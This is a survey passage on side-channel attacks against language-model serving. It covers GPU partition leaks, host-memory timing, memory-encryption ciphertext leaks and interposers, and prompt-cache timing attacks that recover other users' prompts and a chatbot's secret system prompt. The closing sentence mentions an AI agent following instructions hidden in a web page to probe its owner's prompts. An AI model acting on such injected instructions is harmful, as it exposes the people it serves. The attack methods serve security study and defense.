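Programs on one NVIDIA GPU normally take turns. Wang and Oswald explain that NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service instead runs several programs at once without separating their address spaces, which makes it unsuitable for customers who don't trust each other. Virtual GPUs do have separate address spaces. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, also divides the hardware itself.

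MIG splits a GPU into as many as seven instances. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) write in *Behind Bars* that each instance has its own compute units, share of the L2 cache, memory controllers and memory channels. They confirmed by experiment that a program in one instance can't push another's data out of the L2 cache. This rules out ordinary Prime+Probe on that cache, and should also stop the part of SparLeak that uses the cache to spy on prompts.

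The first generation of MIG didn't divide the last-level TLB between instances. According to Gu and colleagues, Zhang, Allen and colleagues used conflicts in this TLB in 2023 to identify image-recognition models running in another instance. That attack worked only while the model was loading, and NVIDIA says it has closed the leak in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. On an A100, SparLeak might still extract some information about replies from the shared TLB, though nobody seems to have tested this.

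Virtual GPUs have a similar weakness. In 2026, Jin, Guo and Zhang adapted Prime+Probe to the GPUs' TLBs and used it in two attacks between virtual machines.

### Barriers that cross the partitions

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in the second generation of MIG, which NVIDIA designed partly so that several confidential virtual machines could share a GPU. They found one in the L2 cache, even though MIG divides it.

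The leak comes from memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. On an H100, barriers in one instance slightly slow certain memory reads in the others. The GPU issues barriers whenever the CPU launches an operation on it, and running a language model takes many launches. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small older model, needed about 19,000 to answer one prompt. When another instance launched operations continuously, the spy's reads took about 0.7% longer on average, and their timing was steady enough for the spy to detect the difference.

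The spy can therefore track the timing of a model's operations. Operations take longer during prefill, so launches are further apart than during decode, when they follow a faster, regular pattern. Gu and colleagues recorded 20 language models 300 times each, using varied prompts, and trained a classifier that identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.28%.

They also estimated the length of GPT-Neo's replies from how long decode lasted. For replies of 30 to 100 tokens, they got the exact token count 97.4% of the time. Prompt length was harder to measure on some models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, because prefill finishes almost immediately.

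The lengths of the prompt and reply can together suggest what the user is doing. For example, a long prompt with a short reply might be a request for a summary. In vLLM, though, every decode step that Fu and colleagues recorded launched the same operations, so a spy counting launches would learn how many tokens the model wrote but not which ones.

The length attack also needs the model to handle one request at a time. If requests were batched, the spy might see several replies end but couldn't tell which user each belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue that people mostly use MIG for light workloads, where single requests are common. This is plausible because each instance has only a fraction of the GPU. A third customer's launches would add noise, because the spy can't distinguish them from the victim's.

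The attack also worked on the H200, but not on the older A100 and A30, where launching an operation doesn't issue these barriers. Gu and colleagues couldn't test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA hadn't released the necessary driver.

One suggested defense is for a customer to rent a second instance and issue barriers there at random times. This would hide the real pattern, but the customer would have to pay for the extra instance. Issuing the barriers in the model's own instance would avoid that expense but could slow the model considerably. Another option is to combine the model's operations into fewer, longer ones, which can also improve performance but takes a lot of engineering work, especially when the software depends on closed-source libraries.

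### Page migration on Grace Hopper

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found two more leaks between MIG instances, this time on NVIDIA's GH200 Grace Hopper. The GH200 combines a 72-core CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module, and the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. After the GPU reads a region enough times (256 by default), the driver moves the page the GPU is using into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

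The hardware has 256 counters to track these reads, each covering a 2 MB region, and all MIG instances share them. One program can evict another's counter, much as it could evict a cache line. The other program's count then starts again, so its page moves later than expected.

The other leak comes from the driver, which also serves every instance. It moves pages in several steps and may have to wait at each step while it handles another customer's work. The spy repeatedly triggers moves of its own pages and counts how many more reads it can make before each page arrives. On an idle machine, the count is usually 20 to 30.

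The spy used these delays to identify, with up to 94% accuracy, which of 20 small language models was running. It did about as well with 25 GPU programs and slightly worse, at 89%, with 25 standard CPU programs. It also estimated the total number of prompt and reply tokens Gemma 3 1B had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

These attacks would probably work less well against a real chatbot service. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, where it identified the language model with 72% accuracy, compared with 5% expected from guessing. But the classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, and a busy service loads its model once and then keeps it in memory.

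The length estimate has a similar problem. It depended on a pattern at the end of decode that seems to come from the program shutting down. The test also used only 20 prompts, run one at a time, on a slow model that took about 39 seconds to generate 128 tokens. At that speed, an error of 4.6 tokens is about 1.4 seconds. If the error in seconds stayed the same for a model generating 40 tokens a second, the estimate would be off by nearly 60 tokens.

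NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, saying that the leak is coarse-grained and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack doesn't require the victim and the spy to share NVLink. They seem to be right, since the leaks come from the counters and the driver. But NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, because the attack revealed only the workload and its approximate length.

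A more precise attack may be possible. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say that a spy whose page is in the same 2 MB region as the victim's could estimate the victim's number of reads to within 5%. But a 2 MB region could hold hundreds of embedding rows, so the count alone wouldn't identify a token.

The proposed defense is to give each MIG instance its own counters and keep its driver work separate. Virtual GPUs already provide separate drivers, but NVIDIA doesn't support them on Arm processors such as the GH200's. Virtual GPUs also might not be enough. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite *MIGraine* (Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, 2026), which showed that page faults leak information between MIG instances even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

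### Separate GPUs, shared host memory

Renting a whole GPU avoids the leaks between MIG instances, but not necessarily those in the rest of the server. Several earlier attacks timed traffic on the PCIe bus. Gu and colleagues point out that these attacks only work if the victim moves a lot of data between the CPU and GPU, such as when it is training a model or running one too large for the GPU's memory.

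*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak at the memory controller. The spy and the victim use separate GPUs with no NVLink between them. The spy repeatedly reads its own data in host memory, and those reads slow down when the victim's GPU writes to host memory through the same controller.

The slowdown in the spy's reads depends mostly on how many different pages the victim writes to. When the victim wrote at a constant 4 GB a second, spreading the writes over a large area slowed the spy's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while keeping them within a small area had almost no effect. The likely cause is the IOMMU, which translates the memory addresses used by devices such as GPUs. Writing to many pages makes it look up many translations in host memory, and those lookups probably compete with the spy's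 reads. The effect disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on.

They then spied on language models that kept part of their data in host memory. On a server with two processors, they recorded how long each burst of activity lasted and used this to estimate the length of the reply. Their main measure was the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual lengths, which is 1 when the estimates rank all the replies correctly and was between 0.95 and 0.998 for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

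Those figures cover only the cases where the spy could detect where each reply started and ended. With the three larger models, it did so in six of nine trials. The researchers also fixed the length of each reply in advance. When they let the model end its replies at any point, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The requests had to be at least a couple of seconds apart, and the server's memory had to be under load. The spy could create that load itself, but an operator might notice.

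The duration can also show whether a model refused to answer, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack had a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, which is the average of its accuracy on refusals and on answers. It was much less reliable on the 14-billion-parameter version and didn't work on Mistral-7B, which answered almost all the prompts it was expected to refuse. The attacker learns only whether the model refused, which gives some indication of the prompt's content.

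Many services may not be exposed to this attack. Song and colleagues tested four configurations of vLLM with LMCache, which moves KV cache data to host memory, and in all of them the spy did no better than chance at detecting when the model was active. This setup writes to host memory in short bursts, while the vulnerable models wrote to it almost continuously.

The best defense is to place customers on separate memory controllers. A victim on the same controller slowed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for one on a different controller. A large server often has a controller for each processor, so an operator could separate customers by choosing which GPUs to rent to each. The victim can also write to a constant amount of memory. When this amount was kept at 256 MiB, an attack that distinguished large transfers from small ones did no better than chance, even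 after the attacker retrained for the defense. Song and colleagues didn't measure how much this would slow a real service.

### A processor unit that powers down

*GATEBLEED* exploits a shared resource that the attacker and victim don't have to use at the same time. Intel's matrix-multiplication unit powers down in stages when idle, so an instruction that takes 50 cycles right after the unit has been used can take 20,000 after a long pause. An attacker on the same core runs and times this instruction to learn whether the victim used the unit recently.

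The tests ran on a Xeon Gold 5420+. The attack on expert selection worked only when one expert was several layers deeper than the other. It was right 90% of the time with a gap of five layers and 69% of the time with a gap of three, but did no better than guessing with a gap of two.

Another test used a 24-layer model that stopped after layer 12 if it was already confident. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so stopping early suggests that an input was in the training data. The spy was right 81% of the time. This attack reveals information about the model's training data rather than a user's prompt, and it works only on models that stop early.

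The same delay can carry information over a network. The researchers combined it with Spectre, an attack that can make a processor leak data from memory through timing, and sent 8-bit secrets at about one bit every 15 seconds. In principle this could leak a prompt, but 1,000 characters would take about 33 hours, and the victim's server would need to contain suitable vulnerable code.

Keeping the matrix unit fully powered would close the leak but use up to 12% more power, while keeping it in its lowest-power state would make programs 35% slower. The operating system could instead reset the unit whenever a core switches programs. Resetting adds less than 2% to power use and running time at fewer than ten switches a second, but at 1,000 switches a second it increases power use by 11.6% and makes programs 30% slower. In June 2024, Lenovo released a firmware update that addresses the most serious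 forms of the attack.

### How much information could these channels carry?

The speed of a covert channel gives a rough idea of how much a spy could learn from it at best:

| Attack | Shared resource | Speed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | L2 cache of another GPU | 3.95 MB/s | 1.3% |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Page-migration counters | 8,500 bits/s | 1.5% |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GPU driver | 8,100 bits/s | 4%, but only about half of runs worked |
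| Gu and colleagues | Barriers in the L2 cache | 1,570 bits/s | Speed already allows for errors |
| Song and colleagues | Host memory controller | 20 bits/s | 0–2% |

The host-memory channel is too slow to carry a model's reply as it is generated, even with the victim's help. At about 17 bits per token, a model writing 40 tokens a second produces about 680 bits a second. A spy who could predict the text well enough to need only four bits per token would still have to receive 160 bits a second.

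The other channels in the table are fast enough, but only because the sender deliberately encodes its message as delays. A language model would leak text this way only if its normal operation produced different delays for different tokens. MoEcho and SparLeak showed that expert selection and sparse attention can cause this, but dense models mostly perform the same operations for every token. A faster covert channel therefore wouldn't necessarily help an attacker recover a dense model's text.

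## What memory encryption leaves visible

A trusted execution environment (TEE) stops a hostile host from reading prompts or weights in memory, but the host can still learn which pages the program uses, for example through page faults, and how long each step takes. On some machines, the host can also read the encrypted data and check whether a block has changed.

Addresses and timing alone can reveal a lot. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) describes an attack on an interpreter running under SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of Intel TDX. The attack recovered substantially more of the confidential code from a single recording than a similar attack on SGX had, but it was extremely slow because it stopped the machine after every instruction.

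### When the same value encrypts to the same bytes

SEV-SNP encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. In the notation of Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, a value *v* stored at address *a* becomes

*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*, where *m* = *T*(*a*)

Here *P* is encryption with a secret key, *T* turns the address into a mask, and ⊕ is XOR. Because of the mask, the same value encrypts to different ciphertexts at different addresses, but always to the same ciphertext at a given address.

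Suppose a program checks four patients for asthma and writes each answer to the same block of memory, and nothing else in the block changes. If the answers are no, no, yes, no, the ciphertexts might begin 7F, 7F, C2, 7F. An observer can't decrypt them but can see that the third answer differs from the others. An observer who also knows one patient's answer can therefore work out the other three.

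Researchers call this a *ciphertext side channel*. It works even against constant-time code, whose timing and memory addresses don't depend on the key. Such code might always write to the same two memory locations but swap their contents only when a key bit is 1. As *Cipherfix* (2022) explains, the ciphertext changes only if the swap happened, which reveals the bit.

The memory addresses that a dense neural network accesses don't depend on the contents of its input, but the values it writes depend on both the input and the weights.

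### Copying a network's abilities

Yuan and colleagues used repeated ciphertexts to steal neural networks. The useful repeats come from the network's intermediate results, since the weights don't change while it runs. Two decimal numbers rarely match exactly, but ReLU produces many exact zeros, and other common activation functions give almost the same output for all very large inputs. The pattern of repeats depends partly on the weights.

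The attack uses a *hyper-network*, a neural network that produces weights for another network, to turn the pattern of repeats into replacement weights that do the same job. It doesn't recover the original weights. The attackers train the hyper-network on their own data, which must be of the same general type as the victim model's, such as chest X-rays. They don't need to query the victim model or know its structure.

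These are the results for ResNet:

| Task | Original's accuracy | Replacement's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Chest X-rays, two classes | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| CIFAR10 photographs, two classes | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| ImageNet photographs, ten classes | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| ImageNet, 21 replacements voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

A replacement also reduces the number of queries an attacker needs for ordinary model theft. To match the accuracy of the original CIFAR10 network, an attacker starting from scratch had to query the victim to label a set of images at least 80% as large as the victim's training set. An attacker starting from the replacement needed a set about 15% as large as the training set.

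The researchers simulated the recordings for ResNet and the other smaller networks because the tool for tracking individual memory writes didn't work with the firmware they needed. They used a coarser tool on a vision transformer, but recovered only its attention layers and treated the rest of the model as public.

The method is also a poor fit for language models because it builds a separate replacement for each possible answer. That is manageable for ten kinds of photograph but not for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *Cipher Steal* (2025), a related attack, recovers a network's inputs instead of its weights, which is closer to the threat chatbot users face.

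### Finding the zeros

An attacker watching for repeats normally has to catch a program writing to the same place more than once. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn which blocks contain zeros even if the program never rewrites them.

A host sometimes needs to move a protected page, for example to defragment memory. The secure hardware moves the page and re-encrypts it for its new address. If the host moves many pages to the same address, one at a time, the hardware encrypts them all with the same masks. The most common ciphertext at each position then almost certainly represents the most common value in memory, which is usually zero. Sampling 4,096 pages took about eight seconds. The host can then move any other page to that address and see which of its blocks are all zeros.

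Yan and colleagues tested the method on an AMD server and reconstructed the rough shape of a head from a CT scan that the protected machine was processing. They also applied it to ReLULLaMA-13B, a version of Llama 2 that uses ReLU and has 13,824 neurons per layer. Each block holds four neurons' values, so the host learns only whether all four are zero, which gives 3,456 yes-or-no facts per layer.

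The test prompts all asked for the latitude and longitude of a named place. The researchers trained a linear model on 31,668 prompts to predict the coordinates from these facts, then tested it on another 7,917. The predictions had an R² of 0.80 (1 is perfect) at 60% of the way through the language model's layers, and usually fell on or near the right continent. Earlier work had reached 0.896 with full access to the original Llama model's internal values.

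This is much weaker than recovering a prompt, because the attacker knew the wording of the question and had to infer only the place. The researchers also simulated the attacker's view by recording the neurons directly and grouping them in fours, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work on a live model.

This method exposes a gap in one defense against Jo and colleagues' page-fault attack. Computing every neuron hides which weights the model needs, but the software would still write ReLU's zeros to memory, where this method could find them. Models with smoother activation functions should leak less.

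The three main kinds of confidential virtual machine all use address-based encryption, but they give the host different powers. Yan and colleagues compare them as follows:

| Platform | Can the host move protected pages? | Can it use the page-fault channel? | Can it read the ciphertext? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless ciphertext hiding is on |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | No |
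| Arm CCA | No known way | No known way | No |

### Tapping the memory bus

An attacker with physical access can still read ciphertext when the host's software is blocked from reading it. A server's main memory is on modules separate from the processor, and the attacker can place a device called an *interposer* between a module and the processor to record the traffic.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that observing the memory bus reveals which addresses a program uses, because SGX encrypts the data but not the addresses. They attacked a spell checker and Memcached, a program that stores data for quick lookup, and recovered most of the sensitive data from a single run.

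A spell checker looks up words in a table, much as a tokenizer does, so a similar attack on a language model seems plausible. But the bus carries only reads that miss the processor's caches, and a small tokenizer table might stay in the cache. An embedding table is usually too big for the cache, so its lookups would be easier to observe if they ran on the CPU.

Bus attacks once seemed too expensive for most attackers. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. In 2025, researchers demonstrated WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks on older DDR4 memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, the protection against tampering. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) then built an interposer for current DDR5 memory for less than $1,000, using secondhand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering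 irons.

Chuang and colleagues mainly targeted *attestation*, the process by which a TEE proves to a remote user that it is genuine and running the expected software. The proof depends on a secret key in the processor. By matching repeated ciphertexts, they extracted this key from an Intel machine that had passed every check as fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign false proofs for any computer, including one with no protection.

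They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, so a chatbot interface running without a TEE appeared to be running on protected hardware.

For a confidential AI service, a stolen attestation key is worse than any leak of memory addresses or repeated ciphertext. With the key, an attacker can forge an attestation that the user's software accepts. The software then sends the prompt to a machine where the attacker can read it directly instead of having to reconstruct it. The attacker still needs a way to direct users to that machine, which is easy for a dishonest operator and harder for an outsider.

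### What a protected GPU adds

NVIDIA's H100 extends the TEE to the GPU. The weights, the KV cache and the model's intermediate results stay in memory inside the GPU's package, so there is no separate memory module where an attacker could insert an interposer. Lee and colleagues' OTRO therefore treats this memory and the GPU's L2 cache as trusted. It also assumes that the system encrypts all traffic between the CPU and GPU.

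This should block the attacks on neurons by Jo and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, as long as the whole model runs on the GPU. If the serving software moves part of the KV cache to the CPU's memory to save space, that part leaves the package and only the CPU's encryption protects it.

The CPU usually still runs the tokenizer and detokenizer, which both leak, as well as the request scheduler and the GPU driver. Wang and Oswald note that most GPU TEEs rely on a CPU TEE to protect that driver, so a weakness in the CPU's protection can undermine the GPU's.

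Some systems avoid GPU TEEs by disguising data with random noise before sending it to an ordinary GPU. Because one such system reused its noise, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) were able to recover the secrets protecting a layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes (*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*).

### What the companies promise

Intel designed TDX to keep data confidential and unaltered even if an attacker controls the host's operating system, its firmware or other virtual machines. It doesn't guarantee that the service will keep running, since a host can always switch a machine off. According to Intel's 2025 security notice *TEE.fail*, attacks with a physical interposer remain outside the scope of this protection.

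AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware update against bus attacks, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. AMD did accept Yan and colleagues' software attack as a vulnerability.

These limits are hard to reconcile with how companies market the technology. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is one of the main threats.

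Google examined TDX with Intel's help in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that let a host take complete control of a protected machine and four that leaked memory from Intel's security module. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. The review excluded attacks that reveal a program's memory accesses, so it does not show whether the tokenizer is safe from them. According to the report, customers must decide for themselves whether a confidential machine is trustworthy enough for their work.

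According to Lee and colleagues, Meta makes a broader promise to users that its Private Processing system, which can summarize WhatsApp messages, keeps their data hidden from the cloud provider and from Meta itself. They say Microsoft and Google are building similar services. When asked about TEE.fail, Meta said WhatsApp had extra protections to stop attackers from impersonating its servers, but didn't dispute that the attack could still extract secrets from the hardware.

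A promise that even the operator can't read the data is the hardest to keep, because the operator or its data-center provider has physical access to the servers. Memory encryption makes spying harder for an employee with only remote access, but users also depend on locks, cameras and honest staff to protect their data from someone who can open the server.

### Repairs and their status

AMD's *ciphertext hiding* stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory. It requires a fifth-generation EPYC processor and a particular memory feature, and the customer's virtual machine must request it. When Yan and colleagues checked the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds in 2025, none supported it. It also doesn't stop an interposer, which Chuang and colleagues later used to recover signing keys from a protected AMD machine.

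Preventing the host from moving pages would stop Yan and colleagues' method, but not attacks that watch for repeats at a single address. The host would also lose a useful way to reorganize memory.

The most complete solution to repeated ciphertexts is to encrypt the same value differently each time. This takes extra space and time because the processor must store a counter for every block. Intel's earlier SGX processors did this for at most 512 MB of memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so the solution would require new hardware. It would hide repeated values but not memory addresses.

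Software can help in the meantime. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that automatically finds vulnerable cryptographic code, and *Cipherfix* describes a way to protect it. For neural networks, Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount of random noise to intermediate results before writing them to memory. They didn't test this, but it seems promising because networks usually tolerate small errors.

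Another option is to put random data in every block, which SecurityWeek lists among the proposed defenses against WireTap. Reserving four of each block's 16 bytes for this would make accidental repeats very rare, but the protected data would need a third more memory.

Some blockchain services are starting to guard against false attestations by checking that a server is in a secure data center, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in safe locations. AI services could do the same. This would stop an attacker from using a stolen key to pass off a home computer as a protected server, but it wouldn't protect users from a dishonest data-center operator.

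## Timing attacks on shared prompt caches

A prompt cache holds KV data that the serving software keeps after a request ends. If a service shares the cache between users, a remote attacker can learn what other people have asked by timing the replies to their own requests. The attacker doesn't need to share a processor with the victim, as long as both users' requests reach the same cache.

### Reusing the start of a prompt

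Suppose one user asks "Is asthma hereditary?" and another later asks "Is asthma contagious?" A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software needs to compute the KV data for "Is asthma" only once for both prompts. If a third user asks "Can you tell me if asthma is hereditary?", the software can't reuse the cached data because that prompt starts with a different token.

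*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that vLLM, LMCache and SGLang (another popular serving program) look up cached data by its tokens alone. Unless the operator or client restricts the lookup, one user's request can match cached data from any other user's request.

In a simple model, the time to the first token of the reply is

*T* = *a* + *c*(*n* − *k*)

where the prompt has *n* tokens, the first *k* are already in the cache, *c* is the time to process one token, and *a* covers everything else, such as the network and the queue. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate *c* at about 0.045 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100. Loading a cached token takes less than a microsecond. A 2,000-token prefix would therefore save about 90 milliseconds, and an unusually quick reply shows that someone has recently sent the same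 prefix. A single token saves so little that normal variation in network delays can easily hide it.

### Guessing the next token

An attacker who already knows that a prompt begins with "Is asthma" can add different words and see which one matches more of the cache. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token prompts, but guessing one position at a time takes at most 2.56 million attempts. Using a language model to suggest likely tokens first reduces the number of attempts much further.

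Many caches match only whole blocks of tokens, so the attacker has to guess a whole block correctly to see any difference. If ten tokens are plausible at each position, a 16-token block has 10¹⁶ plausible versions. In simulations by Song and colleagues, the attack recovered 91.5% of tokens when the cache matched one token at a time but 49.0% when it matched four, and the average number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested vLLM with 16-token blocks and puts DeepSeek's blocks at 64 tokens and OpenAI's at 128. Large blocks help less if the attacker already knows most of the text in them, as with a standard form.

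The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so a repeated guess would get a quick reply even if it was wrong. This means the attacker can't average out the noise by simply repeating a measurement. They must first evict the old data, and then the victim's prompt has to enter the cache again.

### Reading the order of replies

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order in which SGLang serves waiting requests instead of measuring such small time differences. By default, the version they tested served the request with the longest cached prefix first. The attacker sends a group of guesses along with filler requests that keep the server busy. A correct guess matches one more token than the others, so its reply comes back before theirs.

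The researchers ran Llama 2 13B on one A100 and used the same model to suggest guesses. They tried to recover whole prompts with no background knowledge, and then only the user's own words in prompts whose template they knew:

| Type of prompt | Whole prompts fully recovered | Guesses per token | User inputs fully recovered | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with blanks | 56 of 180 | 212 | 170 of 180 | 132 |
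| Role-playing requests | 120 of 153 | 126 | 151 of 153 | 68 |
| Short instructions | 899 of 1,000 | 172 | 997 of 1,000 | 50 |

Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% for whole prompts, but they count partial recovery as success. The attack fully recovered only 31% of the templates with blanks, which came from an online prompt marketplace.

The number of guesses also varied widely between tokens. More than 90% took fewer than ten guesses, while "Frank", the start of "Frankish", took 4,093 without background knowledge and 24 with it. Private details can take few guesses to recover if the choices are limited. An attacker who knew the template for a diet and exercise plan recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses.

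These counts exclude the dozens of filler requests that each round of guessing needs, and they were measured with only one user sending prompts. In a separate test with more than 200 simulated users, the attack recovered shorter passages because new requests pushed the target out of the cache sooner. Each simulated user sent about one request every four minutes, so 200 users together sent less than one request a second. Wu and colleagues didn't test a public cloud service, where the attacker's guesses might go to a different GPU from the victim's prompt.

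*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of attack more efficient by improving the guesses. General-purpose models are poor at predicting specialized words, which are often the sensitive ones. In "Patient presents skin rash", for example, "skin" ranked 478th among the model's guesses. Wang and colleagues automatically found such words in public medical and financial texts and trained the guessing model to rank them above the wrong words it had confidently predicted.

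This reduced the number of requests per token by a factor of up to 12.48, with the largest reduction for financial questions and a 3-billion-parameter model. The attacker must know the general subject of the victim's prompts, which is realistic for a malicious employee at a hospital that runs its own chatbot. However, better guesses don't make cache hits easier to detect.

### Measuring the delay directly

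Song and colleagues timed the replies, so they didn't need SGLang's serving order. They targeted a chatbot's secret system prompt. The chatbot added the prompt to every user's message, so the attacker could put it back in the cache at any time and repeat the measurement.

They tested the attack over a local network on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A single measurement detected 88% of one-token matches, with false alarms on 10% of wrong guesses. Ten measurements raised detection to 99% and cut false alarms to 0.3%. In the full attack, each recovered token took an average of 5.57 guesses. For each guess, the attacker timed the guess and a prompt known not to match ten times each, for a total of about 111 requests per token.

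Of the 200 system prompts that Song and colleagues attacked, the best 100 yielded an average of only 11.58 tokens each, and the longest recovered passage was 81 tokens. Their reported recovery accuracy of 89.0% therefore doesn't mean that they recovered 89% of the prompts. The attack stopped after 80 wrong guesses at any position, so the guessing model was the main limit, even though it had been trained on prompts from the same collection.

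Zheng and colleagues instead attacked a medical prompt with fixed wording that the attacker knew. The prompt had fields for the patient's age, gender, illnesses, symptoms and other details. The attacker guessed one field at a time and used links between fields, since age and gender make some illnesses more likely than others.

The test used vLLM and Llama 2 70B. For 1,600-token prompts, timing revealed the exact number of matching blocks 87.13% of the time and almost always correctly indicated whether a whole field matched. The attack recovered the exact illness in 62% of cases, the exact symptoms in 13.5% and the complete input in 12.5%. In one version of the test, the attacker could send 5,000 requests a minute for five minutes, which allowed at most 25,000 guesses for a form with more than 2 × 10⁴² possible inputs.

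### Caches that match meaning

A *semantic cache* stores complete answers. When a new question is close enough in meaning to an earlier one, the software returns the stored answer without running the model. This takes a fraction of a second instead of several seconds, so an attacker can easily tell that the answer was cached. The attacker doesn't need to match the victim's wording, but learns only that someone asked something similar. The answer may reveal more, because the model generated it for another user.

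Song and colleagues tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with requests to plan a meeting about a named patient's treatment. The attacker wanted to know whether anyone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. One probe detected 81.4% of such requests, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%.

With five probes, the average false-alarm rate was 5.6%, but half of the requests in that average were unrelated to the scenario. When the victim had asked about the same person with a different illness, the rate was 15.2%. The attack is therefore better at detecting that someone asked about Alice's health than at identifying her illness.

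Zheng and colleagues also attacked a semantic cache in a system that answered legal questions. They recovered the meaning of 43% to 100% of questions, depending on the type.

### Documents in the middle of a prompt

Many services search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The passages often come after user-specific text, so an ordinary prompt cache can't reuse their KV data for other users. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* that this also defeats the usual timing attack. For a 300-token document, a correct guess saved 17.68 milliseconds when the preceding text also matched. When the preceding text didn't match, the timing difference was only 0.06 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from noise.

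Newer software, including LMCache, can reuse a document's KV data anywhere in a prompt by recomputing only part of it. Sun and colleagues designed SpliceLeak, an attack on this feature. It first uses small steps in the response time to estimate the length of the victim's private text, then guesses the token just before the document and works backward. According to the paper, a correct guess makes the stored data fit better, so the software recomputes less and replies sooner.

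The attack took as few as 63 requests per token and succeeded up to 100% of the time when the private text had a limited number of possible values. The attacker must know which document the victim's prompt contained and share a cache with the victim.

The attack might not work as well elsewhere. The document's KV data depends on all of the private text, so it isn't clear why one correct token after a long stretch of filler should make such a large difference. The second step also needs the exact length of the private text, but the paper describes the first step as precise to a single token in one place and to within 30 tokens in another. Software that always recomputes the same share of the document might not produce the signal at all.

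### What commercial services shared

In August 2024, Song and colleagues sent repeated prompts to 11 commercial services and got faster replies from seven, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek. This showed that the services cached prompts, but not that different customers shared the cache.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested directly whether accounts shared a prompt cache. In September and October 2024, they sent 5,000-token prompts of random letters to 17 providers. One account sent a prompt, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 of the second account's response times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a service as caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

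Timing tests detected caching at eight providers and sharing between unrelated customers at seven: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, not a chat model. OpenAI and Anthropic shared their chat models' cached prompts only within an organization, as they documented. The timings also showed that prompts with different endings could share a cached beginning in OpenAI's embedding model. This is possible only if the model's representation of each token doesn't depend on later tokens, a design detail that OpenAI hadn't published.

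Gu and colleagues could not recover other users' prompts token by token. They could not reliably detect one extra cached token, and accuracy fell toward chance for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. Their results are evidence of a narrower threat, in which the attacker already has a long text and wants to know whether someone else has sent it.

Song and colleagues demonstrated that threat with an app that summarized documents using DeepSeek. All the app's users shared its developer's DeepSeek account. An attacker with copies of 200 documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, could tell with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-alarm rate which ones another user had uploaded. Someone on the other side of a planned merger might learn that a law firm was studying a particular contract.

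At least five providers made changes after the audit, and OpenAI ended cache sharing on its embedding model. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Isonomy* that providers now share cached prompts only within an account. That still exposes people who use the same account through an app or a reseller. Someone with a stolen API key, or an AI agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, could also probe the account owner's prompts.

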